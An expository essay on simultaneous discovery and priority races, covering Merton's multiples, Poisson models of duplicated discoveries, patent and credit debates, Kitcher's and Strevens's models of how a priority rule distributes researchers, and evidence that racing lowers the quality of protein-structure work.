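# Simultaneous invention, priority races and what arriving first deserves

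## What it means to arrive first

People often make the same discovery or invention independently at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each worked out calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each designed a telephone, and their papers reached the United States patent office on the same day. The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases multiples and wrote that the history of science contains thousands of them. A discovery that only one person or team ever makes is a singleton. Merton also counted as multiples cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery made years earlier.

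Whoever reaches a result first usually receives most of the reward. People are in a priority race when they pursue the same result and the reward depends on the order in which they reach it. The rival who arrives after the winner is the runner-up, and the time between the two arrivals is the winner's lead time. Lead times range from a few hours to many years. Among frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models of the day, they are often measured in weeks.

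Scholars have long argued about whether to reward people for arriving first. Economists debated patents especially fiercely between 1850 and 1873, and most of their arguments are still used. Much of the confusion in these debates comes from not separating the different rewards a winner can receive, and the different reasons for thinking the winner should receive them.

### What the winner receives

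Scientists race mainly for credit. Under the priority rule, credit for a discovery goes to whoever made it public first. The discoverer cannot stop anyone from using the result, but gains recognition through citations, a name attached to a theorem, and the jobs and prizes that tend to follow. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) opens with Merton's 1957 remark that a scientist's property in a result is reduced to other people's recognition of his part in it. Because scientists must publish to gain that recognition, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe the priority rule as an incentive scheme for disclosure, which rewards people with standing for giving their knowledge away.

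A patent gives the winner a legal right to exclude others. In *An Economic Review of the Patent System*, Machlup (1958) defined it as a right to call on the state to stop others from making commercial use of a clearly identified invention for a set number of years. The holder may still be unable to use the invention, because some inventions cannot legally be used without a licence under somebody else's earlier patent. The holder can usually exclude a runner-up who made the invention independently, as well as a copyist.

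Patents do not cover scientific discoveries. Machlup noted that many people had thought it unjust to protect the inventor of a gadget but not the scholar who found the principle behind it. Governments everywhere nonetheless rejected proposals to extend patent rights to such discoveries, saying this would be impractical.

A firm can profit from being first without a citation or a patent. Until rivals catch up, the first firm to sell a new product can charge more than it could under competition. The value of this head start depends on how quickly rivals catch up, and economists have never agreed about that. Some of the nineteenth-century writers Machlup surveyed thought the head start would normally pay for the invention. One of them, Albert Schäffle, thought it was long enough for inventions but too short for books. Others believed imitators would wipe out the profit before the inventor had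 recovered the cost. Machlup found no conclusive evidence for either side.

A patent often leads to profit because it lengthens the period in which the winner sells alone, but there may be no buyers for the invention. A firm may also profit for years from a process that it keeps secret and never patents. Critics of the patent system pointed out in the 1860s that inventors who felt sure of keeping a secret had little reason to apply for a patent.

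*Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David, 1985) links these rewards to two communities. Scientists add to a stock of public knowledge and are rewarded according to priority, while technologists seek rents, the private income a discovery brings to those who control it. The division is useful, though one team can belong to both communities and collect credit, a patent and a profit from the same work.

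The rewards also differ in how much they leave for the runner-up. In a winner-take-all scheme, the first to arrive gets everything. Patents come close to this. Credit can be divided more evenly. In Hill and Stein's data on races to describe a protein's structure, the losing paper received 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. In a market without patents, a runner-up can start selling too.

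### Why anyone should pay

One reason to reward the winner is to encourage other people to try. In the version of this incentive argument that Machlup set out, inventors and their backers will not risk enough money if they can expect only the profits that remain once everyone is free to use the idea. Most attempts fail, so the possible gain may have to be many times the expense. Machlup called such a payment "a bait rather than a just reward". If inventors would work just as hard for less, the incentive argument supports paying them less, however admirable they are.

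In his 1934 essay *The Economic Theory Concerning Patents for Inventions*, the economist Arnold Plant explained patents in the same spirit, as control over an invention for a fixed period, which gives the inventor a way to earn an income and should encourage inventing. A similar argument treats the patent as a bargain in which the inventor publishes the method and the state grants exclusive use for a time. The reward is meant to encourage inventors to disclose their methods instead of keeping them secret, and the usual reply is that other people would soon have come upon the idea anyway.

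Desert gives a different kind of reason, which is that the winner merits the reward for what he or she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* divides such a claim into a deserver, a thing deserved, and a desert base, which is the feature that makes the deserver deserve that thing. For example, a researcher may deserve gratitude for perfecting a serum that prevents a disease. Many economists who opposed every other monopoly defended patents on this ground. They held that justice requires a reward in proportion to the usefulness of the service, and that a temporary monopoly roughly provides this because an invention that nobody wants earns nothing.

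A race makes it hard to say what the desert base is. It might be effort, skill, the usefulness of the result, or coming first. The runner-up may match the winner in effort and skill, and may have produced something that would have been just as useful. Coming first is the only one of these that the runner-up certainly lacks, but it is an odd desert base because it depends partly on how fast somebody else was.

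Some philosophers hold that people can deserve something only because of features they are responsible for. On that principle, a winner could claim a reward for the work but would have more trouble claiming one for a rival's slowness. Critics dispute this principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of restaurant patrons who fall ill from spoiled food, who seem to deserve compensation even though they did nothing to cause the illness.

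If an institution's rule gives a certain treatment to people with a certain feature, anyone with that feature is entitled to that treatment. For example, a customer who buys a defective product is entitled to a refund if the seller gave a guarantee. Entitlement and desert can conflict. In the encyclopedia's example, a grandfather leaves his fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild who never respected him, and nothing to a poor and virtuous one who did. The vicious grandchild is entitled to the money without deserving it, though the virtuous one may deserve some of it. Similarly, an athlete who trains for years for a competition that the organisers then cancel may deserve a chance to compete, though no rule entitles her to one.

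Patent holders are entitled to their patents, which Plant described as a form of property "created by statute law". That entitlement settles what a court should do with a valid patent, but not whether a legislature should have created patents, or on what terms.

Some have claimed that inventors have a right to their ideas even without a statute. The French patent law of 1791 declared that a useful new idea belongs primarily to the person who conceived it, and that denying this would violate the rights of man. Critics asked why such a right should lapse after 14 or 17 years. They also observed, in a remark that Machlup quotes, that a man who complains of the theft of his idea still has it. Under the French principle, an idea that two people conceived independently belongs to both, so an exclusive grant to the faster one takes the other's property.

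### Two laboratories, three weeks apart

In a simple example, laboratory A completes an invention, and three weeks later laboratory B, working independently, completes the same one. The invention is worth 100 units a year to the world from the day it first exists until a fixed date ten years after A completes it, when perhaps something better replaces it. Its total value is therefore 100 × 10 = 1,000 units.

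Without A, and with everything else unchanged, B still arrives three weeks later, and the world has the invention for ten years less three weeks. A's lead is therefore worth 100 × 3/52, or about 5.8. A winner-take-all scheme gives A 1,000, about 173 times as much, and gives B nothing.

The example is simplified. Real inventions rarely deliver the same benefit every year, and early versions tend to be worse than later ones. The 1,000 is what the invention is worth to everybody, but a patent holder normally collects only part of that, and the rest goes to customers. There is no obvious way to express scientific credit in the same unit. The value of A's lead also depends on the fixed end date. If the invention were instead useful for exactly ten years from whenever it appeared, a three-week delay would only make all the benefits arrive three weeks later, and A's lead would be worth only as much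 as people value having them sooner.

### What the three weeks leave open

In the example, the invention would have happened anyway, because B was about to finish. Merton thought this was normal in science. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. Opponents of patents had used the same idea a century before. John Lewis Ricardo, a member of the British Parliament, argued in 1851 that useful inventions depend less on any individual than on the progress of society, and saw no need to reward whoever was lucky enough to come up with one first.

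But "anyway" can mean without A or without the reward. B's arrival is good evidence that the invention would have come without A, but no evidence that it would have come without the reward, since both laboratories may have taken up the problem only because there was a prize. A defender of patents can accept everything Merton said about inevitability and still maintain that the money made the invention inevitable.

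The result happened three weeks sooner because of A. Those three weeks measure A's counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without A. A's causal contribution is what A did to bring the result about, whether or not somebody else would have done it. Here that is all of the work, since A's staff had the ideas and ran the experiments, and B's parallel efforts do not change that. Someone who thinks A has earned 1,000 and someone who thinks A has earned 5.8 may agree on every fact and disagree only about which contribution should count.

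The figure of 5.8 also assumes that B worked independently of A. Suppose instead that B was stuck until A's announcement showed which approach works, and then finished in three weeks. B would be a fast follower, a rival who arrives soon after the winner partly by learning from the winner. Without A, B might have needed another two years, in which case A's contribution would be 200, even though B still finished three weeks after A.

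Researchers can sometimes check whether teams worked independently. Hill and Stein use a database to which structural biologists submit results some months before they become public, and they count a race only where each team had submitted before the other's work appeared. Some teams that were still working when a rival published used the rival's structure to help solve their own. These teams were partly independent, and it is hard to say how much the rival's structure sped them up.

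Whether the size of the winner's lead should affect the reward depends on the reason for paying it. If a law promised 1,000 to the first to finish, and A finished first, A is entitled to 1,000 whether the nearest rival was three weeks behind or thirty years. A legislature that finds this too generous can lower the sum for races that have not yet begun, but taking the money from A afterwards would be different, because A may have spent a great deal in reliance on the promise. If the reward is instead justified by what A deserves, the lead may matter a great deal if A deserves it for the difference the work made, or not at all if A deserves it for the work itself.

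The incentive argument depends on what the work cost, which the example has not yet included. If each laboratory had to spend 300 and expected to receive only 5.8 for coming first, neither would have started, and the world would have lost the entire 1,000. The winner still doesn't have to receive 1,000. A laboratory that was certain of winning would start for anything above 300, and one that gave itself an even chance and could bear the risk would want a prize of a little over 600.

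## How often discoveries are made more than once

The example of the two laboratories assumed that B was about to finish. For a century, scholars have been counting how often a winner really has such a rival.

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 essay by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. The list has 148 entries by the count in Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, and in most of them the rivals worked within the same decade. Ogburn and Thomas took these cases as a sign that inventions arrive when a culture is ready for them. Merton later noticed that this idea had itself been discovered more than once, by Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein, and complained that people kept rediscovering it without developing it.

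Merton's study, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), covered 264 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person or team. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five, and 11 had six or more.

### Merton's claim about singletons

Merton went well beyond his 264 cases to argue that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons are the ones that need a special explanation.

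Some singletons turn out to be multiples once historians look at unpublished papers. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English physicist and chemist, kept much of his work on electricity to himself. James Clerk Maxwell's 1879 edition of the manuscripts showed that Cavendish had reached the laws now named after Coulomb and Ohm before either man did. Other multiples never happen because a researcher who is halfway to a result reads that somebody else has it and drops the work, which then appears in no list. Scientists also behave as though they expected rivals. They hurry into print and keep their early work secret, and they quarrel over priority, as Merton had described in 1957.

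This is good evidence that lists of multiples are too short. It is weaker evidence that every discovery belongs on them, because a defender of that claim can always suppose that somebody else would eventually have made any singleton discovery. The claim is testable only if it includes a time limit, such as ten or twenty years.

Merton argued that genius matters even if discoveries would be made anyway. On his account, others would eventually have made each of a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists to make them all. His evidence was that undoubted geniuses had taken part in a great many multiples, each time with different rivals. A genius therefore contributes a large body of work early, though perhaps every result in it would have been found without them.

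### What chance alone would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price asked in 1963 how many discoveries would be made more than once if luck decided who solved what. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of the thousand apples on a tree. The apples stand for problems and the hands for successful attempts. Some apples end up in one hand, some in several, and some in none. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later applied the same mathematics to larger collections of cases.

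If successes fall on problems independently and at random, with an average of μ successes per problem, the Poisson distribution gives the share of problems that exactly k people solve:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

With μ = 1, the formula gives 0.368 for both k = 0 and k = 1, 0.184 for k = 2 and 0.061 for k = 3. A thousand problems then yield 264 multiples, which happens to be the size of Merton's collection, so the two are easy to compare.

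| Independent solvers | Problems per 1,000 in the model | Merton's multiples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | not collected |
| 1 | 368 | not collected |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

In the model, 37 percent of problems go unsolved, 37 percent have one solver and 26 percent have more than one. About 42 percent of solved problems are therefore multiples (26.4 divided by 63.2). The share is higher when counted by successful researcher. The thousand problems produce a thousand successes, and only 368 of these are the only solution to their problem, so 63 percent of successful researchers have at least one independent rival.

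The model gives little support to the idea that discoveries are inevitable. It produces many multiple discoveries, but it also leaves more than a third of all problems unsolved. If one solver had dropped out, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody else would have solved the problem.

The figures for problems with no solver or only one are also extrapolations, since Merton collected neither. They rest entirely on the pattern among the multiples, which fits a Poisson distribution less well than it appears to in the table. In a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets equals μ/3, so Merton's 51 triplets and 179 doublets give a mean of about 0.85. The same method gives 1.3 from his quadruplets and triplets, and 1.8 from his quintuplets and quadruplets. These estimates should be about the same, but they rise with the number of solvers.

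### Larger samples and the long tail

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found this excess of heavily duplicated discoveries in much larger collections. They started from over 40 million journal articles that appeared between 1900 and 2020, and looked for papers that had displaced an earlier one. Their tool was the disruption index, which compares the later papers that cite only the paper in question (Nᵢ), those that cite both it and its references (Nⱼ), and those that cite only its references (Nₖ):

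D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

A paper scores close to 1 if later researchers cite it and stop citing the work it built on. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.88, having displaced a mistaken model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and counted those that had displaced the same most-cited reference as one multiple. They found 624 multiples.

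Among discoveries made more than once, those with many discoverers were far more common than the Poisson model predicts. Li and colleagues found this long tail in Merton's 264 cases, in 1,434 cases that Simonton collected over a decade, and in 880 from a database of protein structures.

One would expect a long tail if some problems attract far more people than others. Suppose that half of all problems average 1.8 successes each and the other half only 0.2, which keeps the overall average at 1. Then 83 percent of the popular problems get solved, and 64 percent of those solutions are multiples. Only 18 percent of the neglected problems get solved, and about 10 percent of those solutions are multiples. A researcher's chance of having a rival therefore depends heavily on how popular the problem is. Li and colleagues conclude from the tail that multiples are not independent events.

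They also conclude that breakthroughs are made more than once and are therefore inevitable. Their method can't establish this, because two papers may displace the same predecessor without reporting the same result. As a check, they showed that a displacing paper shared a field label with its most-cited reference 62 percent of the time, against 1.5 percent by chance. The papers in a group are therefore probably in the same area, but they may not report the same finding.

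The disruption index also has trouble with simultaneous discoveries. If two teams make the same discovery and one cites the other, the index can put one paper at the top and the other at the bottom, as the University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption* explains. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, tried to avoid this by giving every paper two positions in a mathematical space, one based on the work it drew on and the other on the work that drew on it. Two papers whose later influence puts them in almost the same place are candidates for a simultaneous discovery.

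In a 2026 study in *Science Advances*, Kim and colleagues flagged 18,417 pairs of papers as possible simultaneous discoveries and checked 80 highly cited cases by hand. They counted 64 as simultaneous, but in 30 of these the same authors had published twice. That leaves 34 discoveries made by separate teams, or 43 percent of the cases checked. The share among less cited pairs could be quite different.

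Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the method to 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The similarity score alone produced 483,809 pairs, and the two papers with the highest score were unrelated. After Huang removed pairs with a shared author, too few citations or no clear topic, 162 remained, and only 4 were on the same topic. One of those 4 pairs passed a further check. It consists of a paper on how robots fit objects together and a benchmark for safe robot hands, which do not seem to be the same discovery.

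Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics. He suggests that AI researchers post drafts online so quickly that potential rivals read and cite a result instead of reaching it independently. If so, some results would have been discovered more than once had they been posted later. His count may also be low because he looked only at citations between papers submitted to one conference.

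### Rates across ordinary research

None of these collections can show what fraction of all discoveries are multiples. The economist Matt Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's prove only that several people can have the same idea, because nobody compiled the ideas that only one person had. He therefore reviewed studies that began with a whole population of projects, papers or patents.

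The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists in 1966. Of these, 63 percent said a rival had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2 percent said this had already happened on their current project. If the scientists were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5 percent. That is compatible with the 63 percent figure, because someone who runs 40 projects at that risk has a 64 percent chance of being beaten on at least one.

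Other counts of academic work give similar rates. Hill and Stein found that separate teams had independently worked on the same or a closely related structure for 2.9 percent of proteins. Painter and co-authors looked at 3,488 technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine and found that 5.6 percent of them first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate is closer to 2 to 3 percent, because some of those papers had the same authors.

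Patents suggest a much lower rate. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, and its patent office decided between rival claimants. It issued 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compared these with about 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012, which gives a rate of 0.02 percent. This probably understates independent invention, since inventors who discover that somebody else has already patented their idea have little reason to apply. The law professor Mark Lemley, who looked only at celebrated inventions, found rivals for most of them.

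The Poisson model cannot fit both the lists and the censuses with a single average. If only 3 percent of solved problems were multiples, the average would be about 0.06 successes per problem, which would leave 94 percent of problems unsolved. The model would also give only one triplet for every fifty doublets, whereas Merton found about fourteen for every fifty.

Part of the gap arises because Merton counted rediscoveries made years apart, while the censuses mostly count near-ties. The rest is probably due to the importance of the discoveries. Merton's cases were ones that historians had thought worth writing about, and Clancy concludes that multiples are relatively common for ideas whose importance people can see in advance, and uncommon for other ideas.

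### From common to inevitable

A multiple discovery is evidence that a result would have come without any one of its discoverers, but only if they found the same thing. How often they did depends on how broadly the finding is described. *Is Science Inevitable?* describes Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 as both reworking Kurt Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof. They used quite different mathematical systems, and Li and colleagues accept that Church's could have become the dominant one. In this case the conclusion looks inevitable, but the form in which later generations learned it does not. Similarly, the three 1964 papers on the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles acquire mass, describe the same mechanism but differ in what they derive from it.

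*Re-inventing Willis*, a history of repeatedly discovered mathematical models, counts a rediscovery only where people reached the same model by the same route. Even by this strict standard, almost everything in it was discovered at least twice. The theory of branching processes describes how a population whose members reproduce at random grows or dies out. Scholars discovered it at least seven times between 1845 and 1944, in work on subjects as different as family names and nuclear chain reactions.

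The discoverers also have to be independent. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix in 1953, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data to build their own model, so the two teams' agreement is poor evidence that Watson and Crick would have succeeded without her. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) traces related mathematics of sudden transitions through a range of fields and finds between six and twelve cases of convergent discovery, depending on how strictly one defines independence. The neuroscience researchers, for example, had cited a physicist who worked on the same phenomenon.

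People who make the same discovery independently may still have read the same books. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) explains Newton's and Leibniz's calculus this way, with both men searching among the same late seventeenth-century concepts. This does not weaken Merton's argument, since he also held that a shared stock of knowledge makes discoveries likely, but it limits the conclusion to societies that have that stock and people working with it.

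Merton made the same qualification. He wrote that a multiple proves inevitability only under "still poorly identified, conditions", because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. He therefore warned that funders who treat a second team as wasteful duplication and support only one may remove the redundancy that made success likely. A published result can also go unnoticed until somebody finds it again, so several discoverers improve the chance that other scientists will take it up.

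Failed attempts and one-time discoveries that went unrecorded make discoveries look more inevitable than they are, while rivals who stopped because someone else got there first make them look less so. Clancy tried to estimate how long the world might wait if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. If 2 to 3 percent is instead the risk over a two-year project, the range is 74 to 82 percent. But the chance of somebody else publishing could rise as related knowledge grows, and it is surely higher for an important problem that many people are working on.

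Political divisions that cut scientists off from each other have provided a rough test. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the two sides' papers grew less similar in subject every year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans barely worked on. The mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After contact resumed, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

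## The case for rewarding only the first, and the objections

The best-known defences of the priority rule are based on the idea that scientists will discover more, and publish it sooner, if they know beforehand that the credit will go to whoever is first. These defences don't depend on the runner-up having done worse work.

### Why pay only for the first result

Partha Dasgupta and Paul David developed much of this argument. Barba Navaretti and colleagues, including Dasgupta, begin their version by observing that people can use knowledge any number of times without using it up. Karl Marx had noticed the same thing about the laws of electromagnetism, which cost nothing to apply once discovered. Society therefore gains nothing by acquiring the same piece of knowledge twice, and has little reason to pay for the second discovery.

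Society could instead pay scientists for their effort, but nobody else can see how hard a scientist is working. Someone who has found nothing may have been lazy or unlucky, and will claim to have been unlucky. A flat fee for taking up a problem has the same weakness, since scientists collect it whether or not they work hard. Other scientists can check a published result, so a funder can safely pay for that.

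This reasoning might still allow a prize for second place, as in tennis tournaments. Barba Navaretti and colleagues think science usually can't offer one, because it is hard to tell how far behind the loser was when the winner announced the result. A rival could copy the result and claim to have reached it independently.

How serious this problem is depends on what other people can find out about the race. The same economists concede that word of unfinished work gets around when the runners-up are well known. They quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who thought Linus Pauling would almost certainly have found the structure of DNA very soon if Watson and Crick had not. In structural biology, submission dates can show whether teams worked independently, so a prize for second place need not reward copying.

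If scientists were paid only for winning, they would bear all the risk of losing. They couldn't easily borrow against a hoped-for success, because lenders can't tell whether they are working. Barba Navaretti and colleagues conclude that scientists need some pay whether or not they win. Universities provide it by paying them to teach, which the economist Kenneth Arrow called "something of a lucky accident". The argument therefore supports giving the winner the credit on top of a salary that the losers receive too.

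### How a prize spreads researchers out

A prize may also influence which problems and methods scientists choose. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between phlogiston theory and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Just before noon one day, the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment, and the evidence now favours him by the same margin. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession changes sides as soon as the news arrives. Kitcher thought this would be a badly run community, because when the odds are so close, some people should be working on each theory.

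He studied the problem with a model of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models of it. They all agree that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance. If each of them picks the better method, nobody builds models, and the community fails when only model-building would have worked.

In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds when n people use it is

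pᵢ(n) = pᵢ × (1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is its chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each additional person adds less than the one before. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two chances. With N chemists in all, this sum is largest when the number using the better method is

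n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, with p₁ = 0.6 for X-rays, p₂ = 0.3 for model-building and k = 0.2. The formula gives 11.7, so 12 chemists should use X-rays and 8 should build models.

Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery, so they change methods whenever that improves their chance. Kitcher assumed that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, so each person's chance is pᵢ(n)/n. With these numbers, they stop switching when 15 use X-rays and 5 build models, because each then has about a 3.8 percent chance and switching would lower it.

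| How chemists choose | Using X-rays | Building models | Community's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 20 | 0 | 59% |
| Everyone seeks the prize | 15 | 5 | 76% |
| Best possible split | 12 | 8 | 78.5% |

The prize-seekers do much better than the chemists who just pick the better method, but too many of them still use X-rays, because they share in a chance of success that others have already created. The fifteenth X-ray chemist adds only 0.7 percentage points to the community's chance and would add 2.0 by building models instead. But switching would lower the chemist's own chance of the prize to 3.5 percent.

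Prizes work less well when a method needs many people before it has much chance of success. Kitcher modeled such methods with a second formula, in which the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. Suppose there are 100 chemists, the same values of 0.6 and 0.3, and methods that each need 30 people to reach their full potential. If everyone is using X-rays, each chemist has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize, and one who left alone to build models would have only 0.1 percent, so nobody leaves. A laboratory director who moved 20 people together would raise each one's chance to 1.1 percent and the community's chance of success from 60 to 82 percent. Kitcher concluded that some autocracy in laboratories can be useful.

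He reached a similar conclusion about rival theories, where the prize is a reputation for having backed the right one early. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, u₁ the value of having everyone work on the true theory, and u₂ the smaller value of settling the question by developing both. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its present difficulties when enough people work on it. If there are enough scientists to give both theories a proper trial, splitting them is better whenever

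p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

In the phlogiston example, the right-hand side is only 2 percent of u₁, so a split is better unless the true theory is very unlikely to overcome its difficulties or settling the matter is worth very little. Most geologists rejected continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s because it seemed to require impossibly large forces. Kitcher thought it was good that a few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it.

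The model assumes that scientists can estimate the odds and are equally talented. It also assumes a fixed number of scientists, although Kitcher admitted that a prize may draw people away from other fields.

### Why the prize should go to the first team

Kitcher's results depend on a prize for success, but they do not explain why a second success should earn nothing. Strevens (2003) took up that question in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*. He compared reward schemes by how well they distribute scientists among research programmes, meaning groups that pursue the same goal by different routes.

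One scheme would reward scientists for effort and talent, whatever came of their work. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017), summarising Strevens, describes another that would reward every programme according to its expected benefit. Under the priority rule, only the first programme to succeed is rewarded, and its members share the credit in proportion to their contributions. Scientists would spread out across programmes under either of the last two schemes, but more of them would join the promising programmes under the priority rule, because each programme has to beat its rivals as well as succeed.

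Suppose programme A has an 80 percent chance of success with its present staff and programme B has a 40 percent chance. A new researcher would add 5 percentage points to A's chance or 6 to B's. The programmes succeed or fail independently, and if both succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

| What counts | Points added by joining A | Points added by joining B |
|---|---|---|
| Every success | 5 | 6 |
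| Only the first success (priority rule) | 4 | 3.6 |
| Whether anybody succeeds at all | 3 | 1.2 |

The last row gives the benefit to the public if a second success is worthless and speed is unimportant. A higher chance of success in B helps only when A fails, which happens 20 percent of the time, so joining B adds 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. A higher chance of success in A helps whenever B fails, so joining A adds 5 × 0.6 = 3. The researcher should therefore join A. A scheme that rewards every success would send her to B. Under the priority rule, joining B earns her less than the full 6 points because A will probably succeed too and may get there first, so she joins A.

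In this example the priority rule favors the right choice, but by less than it should. If she could add 7 points to B instead of 6, that contribution would be worth 4.2 under the rule, giving her more reason to join B even though joining A would still do more for the public.

Strevens thought the priority rule especially well suited to cases where later successes add little benefit, which he considered characteristic of science. But if programmes A and B were developing two vaccines and patients would benefit from having both, the first row would apply and the priority rule would send the researcher to the wrong programme.

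Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, agreed that it is usually worth running several projects on a problem because nobody knows which will work, but they were less confident that competition would produce the right variety. According to Barba Navaretti and colleagues, Dasgupta and Maskin found that teams competing within science tend to choose projects that are too similar.

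### Unreliable and hasty results

Romero's main objection to Strevens is that the first result may be wrong. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that seemed to show extrasensory perception. In one, people did better on a memory test if they practised the words after taking it. Two editors and four reviewers approved the paper, and it had no methodological flaws by the field's ordinary standards. Reviewers do not normally repeat experiments, so a scientist can establish priority for a finding that nobody else can reproduce.

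Romero cites two large attempts to find out how often this happens. Psychologists who repeated published experiments obtained the original result in about 39 percent of cases. Scientists at the drug company Amgen could reproduce 11 percent of 53 cancer studies they considered landmarks, despite seeking the original researchers' help. A failed replication does not prove the original wrong, and both projects may have chosen unusually doubtful work. Yet in Amgen's sample, researchers cited the irreproducible papers about as often as the others.

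If many first results are unreliable, a second team that independently reaches the same result adds value by making the finding more trustworthy. The first row of the table above then becomes more relevant. A defender of the priority rule could reply that credit should go to the first result that others can reproduce, but the rule gives others little reason to reproduce it. Romero aims the objection mainly at fields that rely on controlled experiments, and he accepts that the rule may be good at spreading people across new projects.

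Racing may also make the first result worse. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates a population of scientists who choose how much data to collect for each study. A larger sample makes a study more reliable but takes longer to collect, which gives rivals more time to publish. The scientists imitate whoever has been most successful. When priority brings large rewards, the population moves over generations towards small, unreliable studies.

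Scoop protection reduced the damage in the model. Under this policy, a journal agrees to consider a paper even if a rival has just published the same finding, so scientists can still earn something from second place and have less reason to hurry. *eLife* and the PLoS journals have adopted it.

Adding a fixed amount of work to the start of every study also helped, because this burdens scientists who run many small studies more than those who run a few large ones. Tiokhin and colleagues give the example of requiring researchers to register their plans in advance. They warn that faster decisions by journals could have the opposite effect.

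The modellers also found that large rewards for negative results, where a study finds no effect, made research worse. In the model a negative result earned the same reward whatever the study's size, and small studies often miss real effects, so scientists could easily earn credit by running many small studies. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a post by one of the modellers, reports that a reviewer thought the main findings rather inevitable given the model's assumptions. The model assumes that good work takes longer and second place earns less, so it is unsurprising that simulated scientists hurry. The model is more informative about which reforms would help than about why scientists hurry.

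*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides direct evidence from protein structures. These suit the purpose because they have standard measures of fit to the experimental data, which don't depend on how interesting the protein is. Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential from what scientists knew before starting it, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

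The high-potential projects were 60 percent more likely to be part of a priority race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also compared structural genomics groups with other scientists. These groups are government-funded teams that describe a wide variety of proteins, and only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. Difficulty alone should make quality fall with importance equally steeply in both groups, but it fell more steeply among the scientists who were racing to publish.

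Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers in several fields said they would work faster and check less if they believed they had many rivals.

Other teams eventually restore most of the lost quality by producing better versions of the same structures. But an improvement nearly always requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that a race had made worse. The range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if the cost of an experiment is less certain. Judging the race as a whole would require subtracting whatever people gained from having a rough structure two months sooner.

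These findings complicate Strevens's defence. He valued the priority rule because it draws more people to promising programmes, but in structural biology the crowding of promising projects makes scientists hurry.

### Secrecy before publication

Scientists have to publish to win priority, but until then they may have good reason to keep quiet. In *Toward a new economics of science*, Dasgupta and David (1994) saw a tension between the duty to share and the urge to win. They gave the example of structural biology, where researchers deliberately delayed releasing their data. Since 1999 most journals have required structural biologists to deposit their data when they publish.

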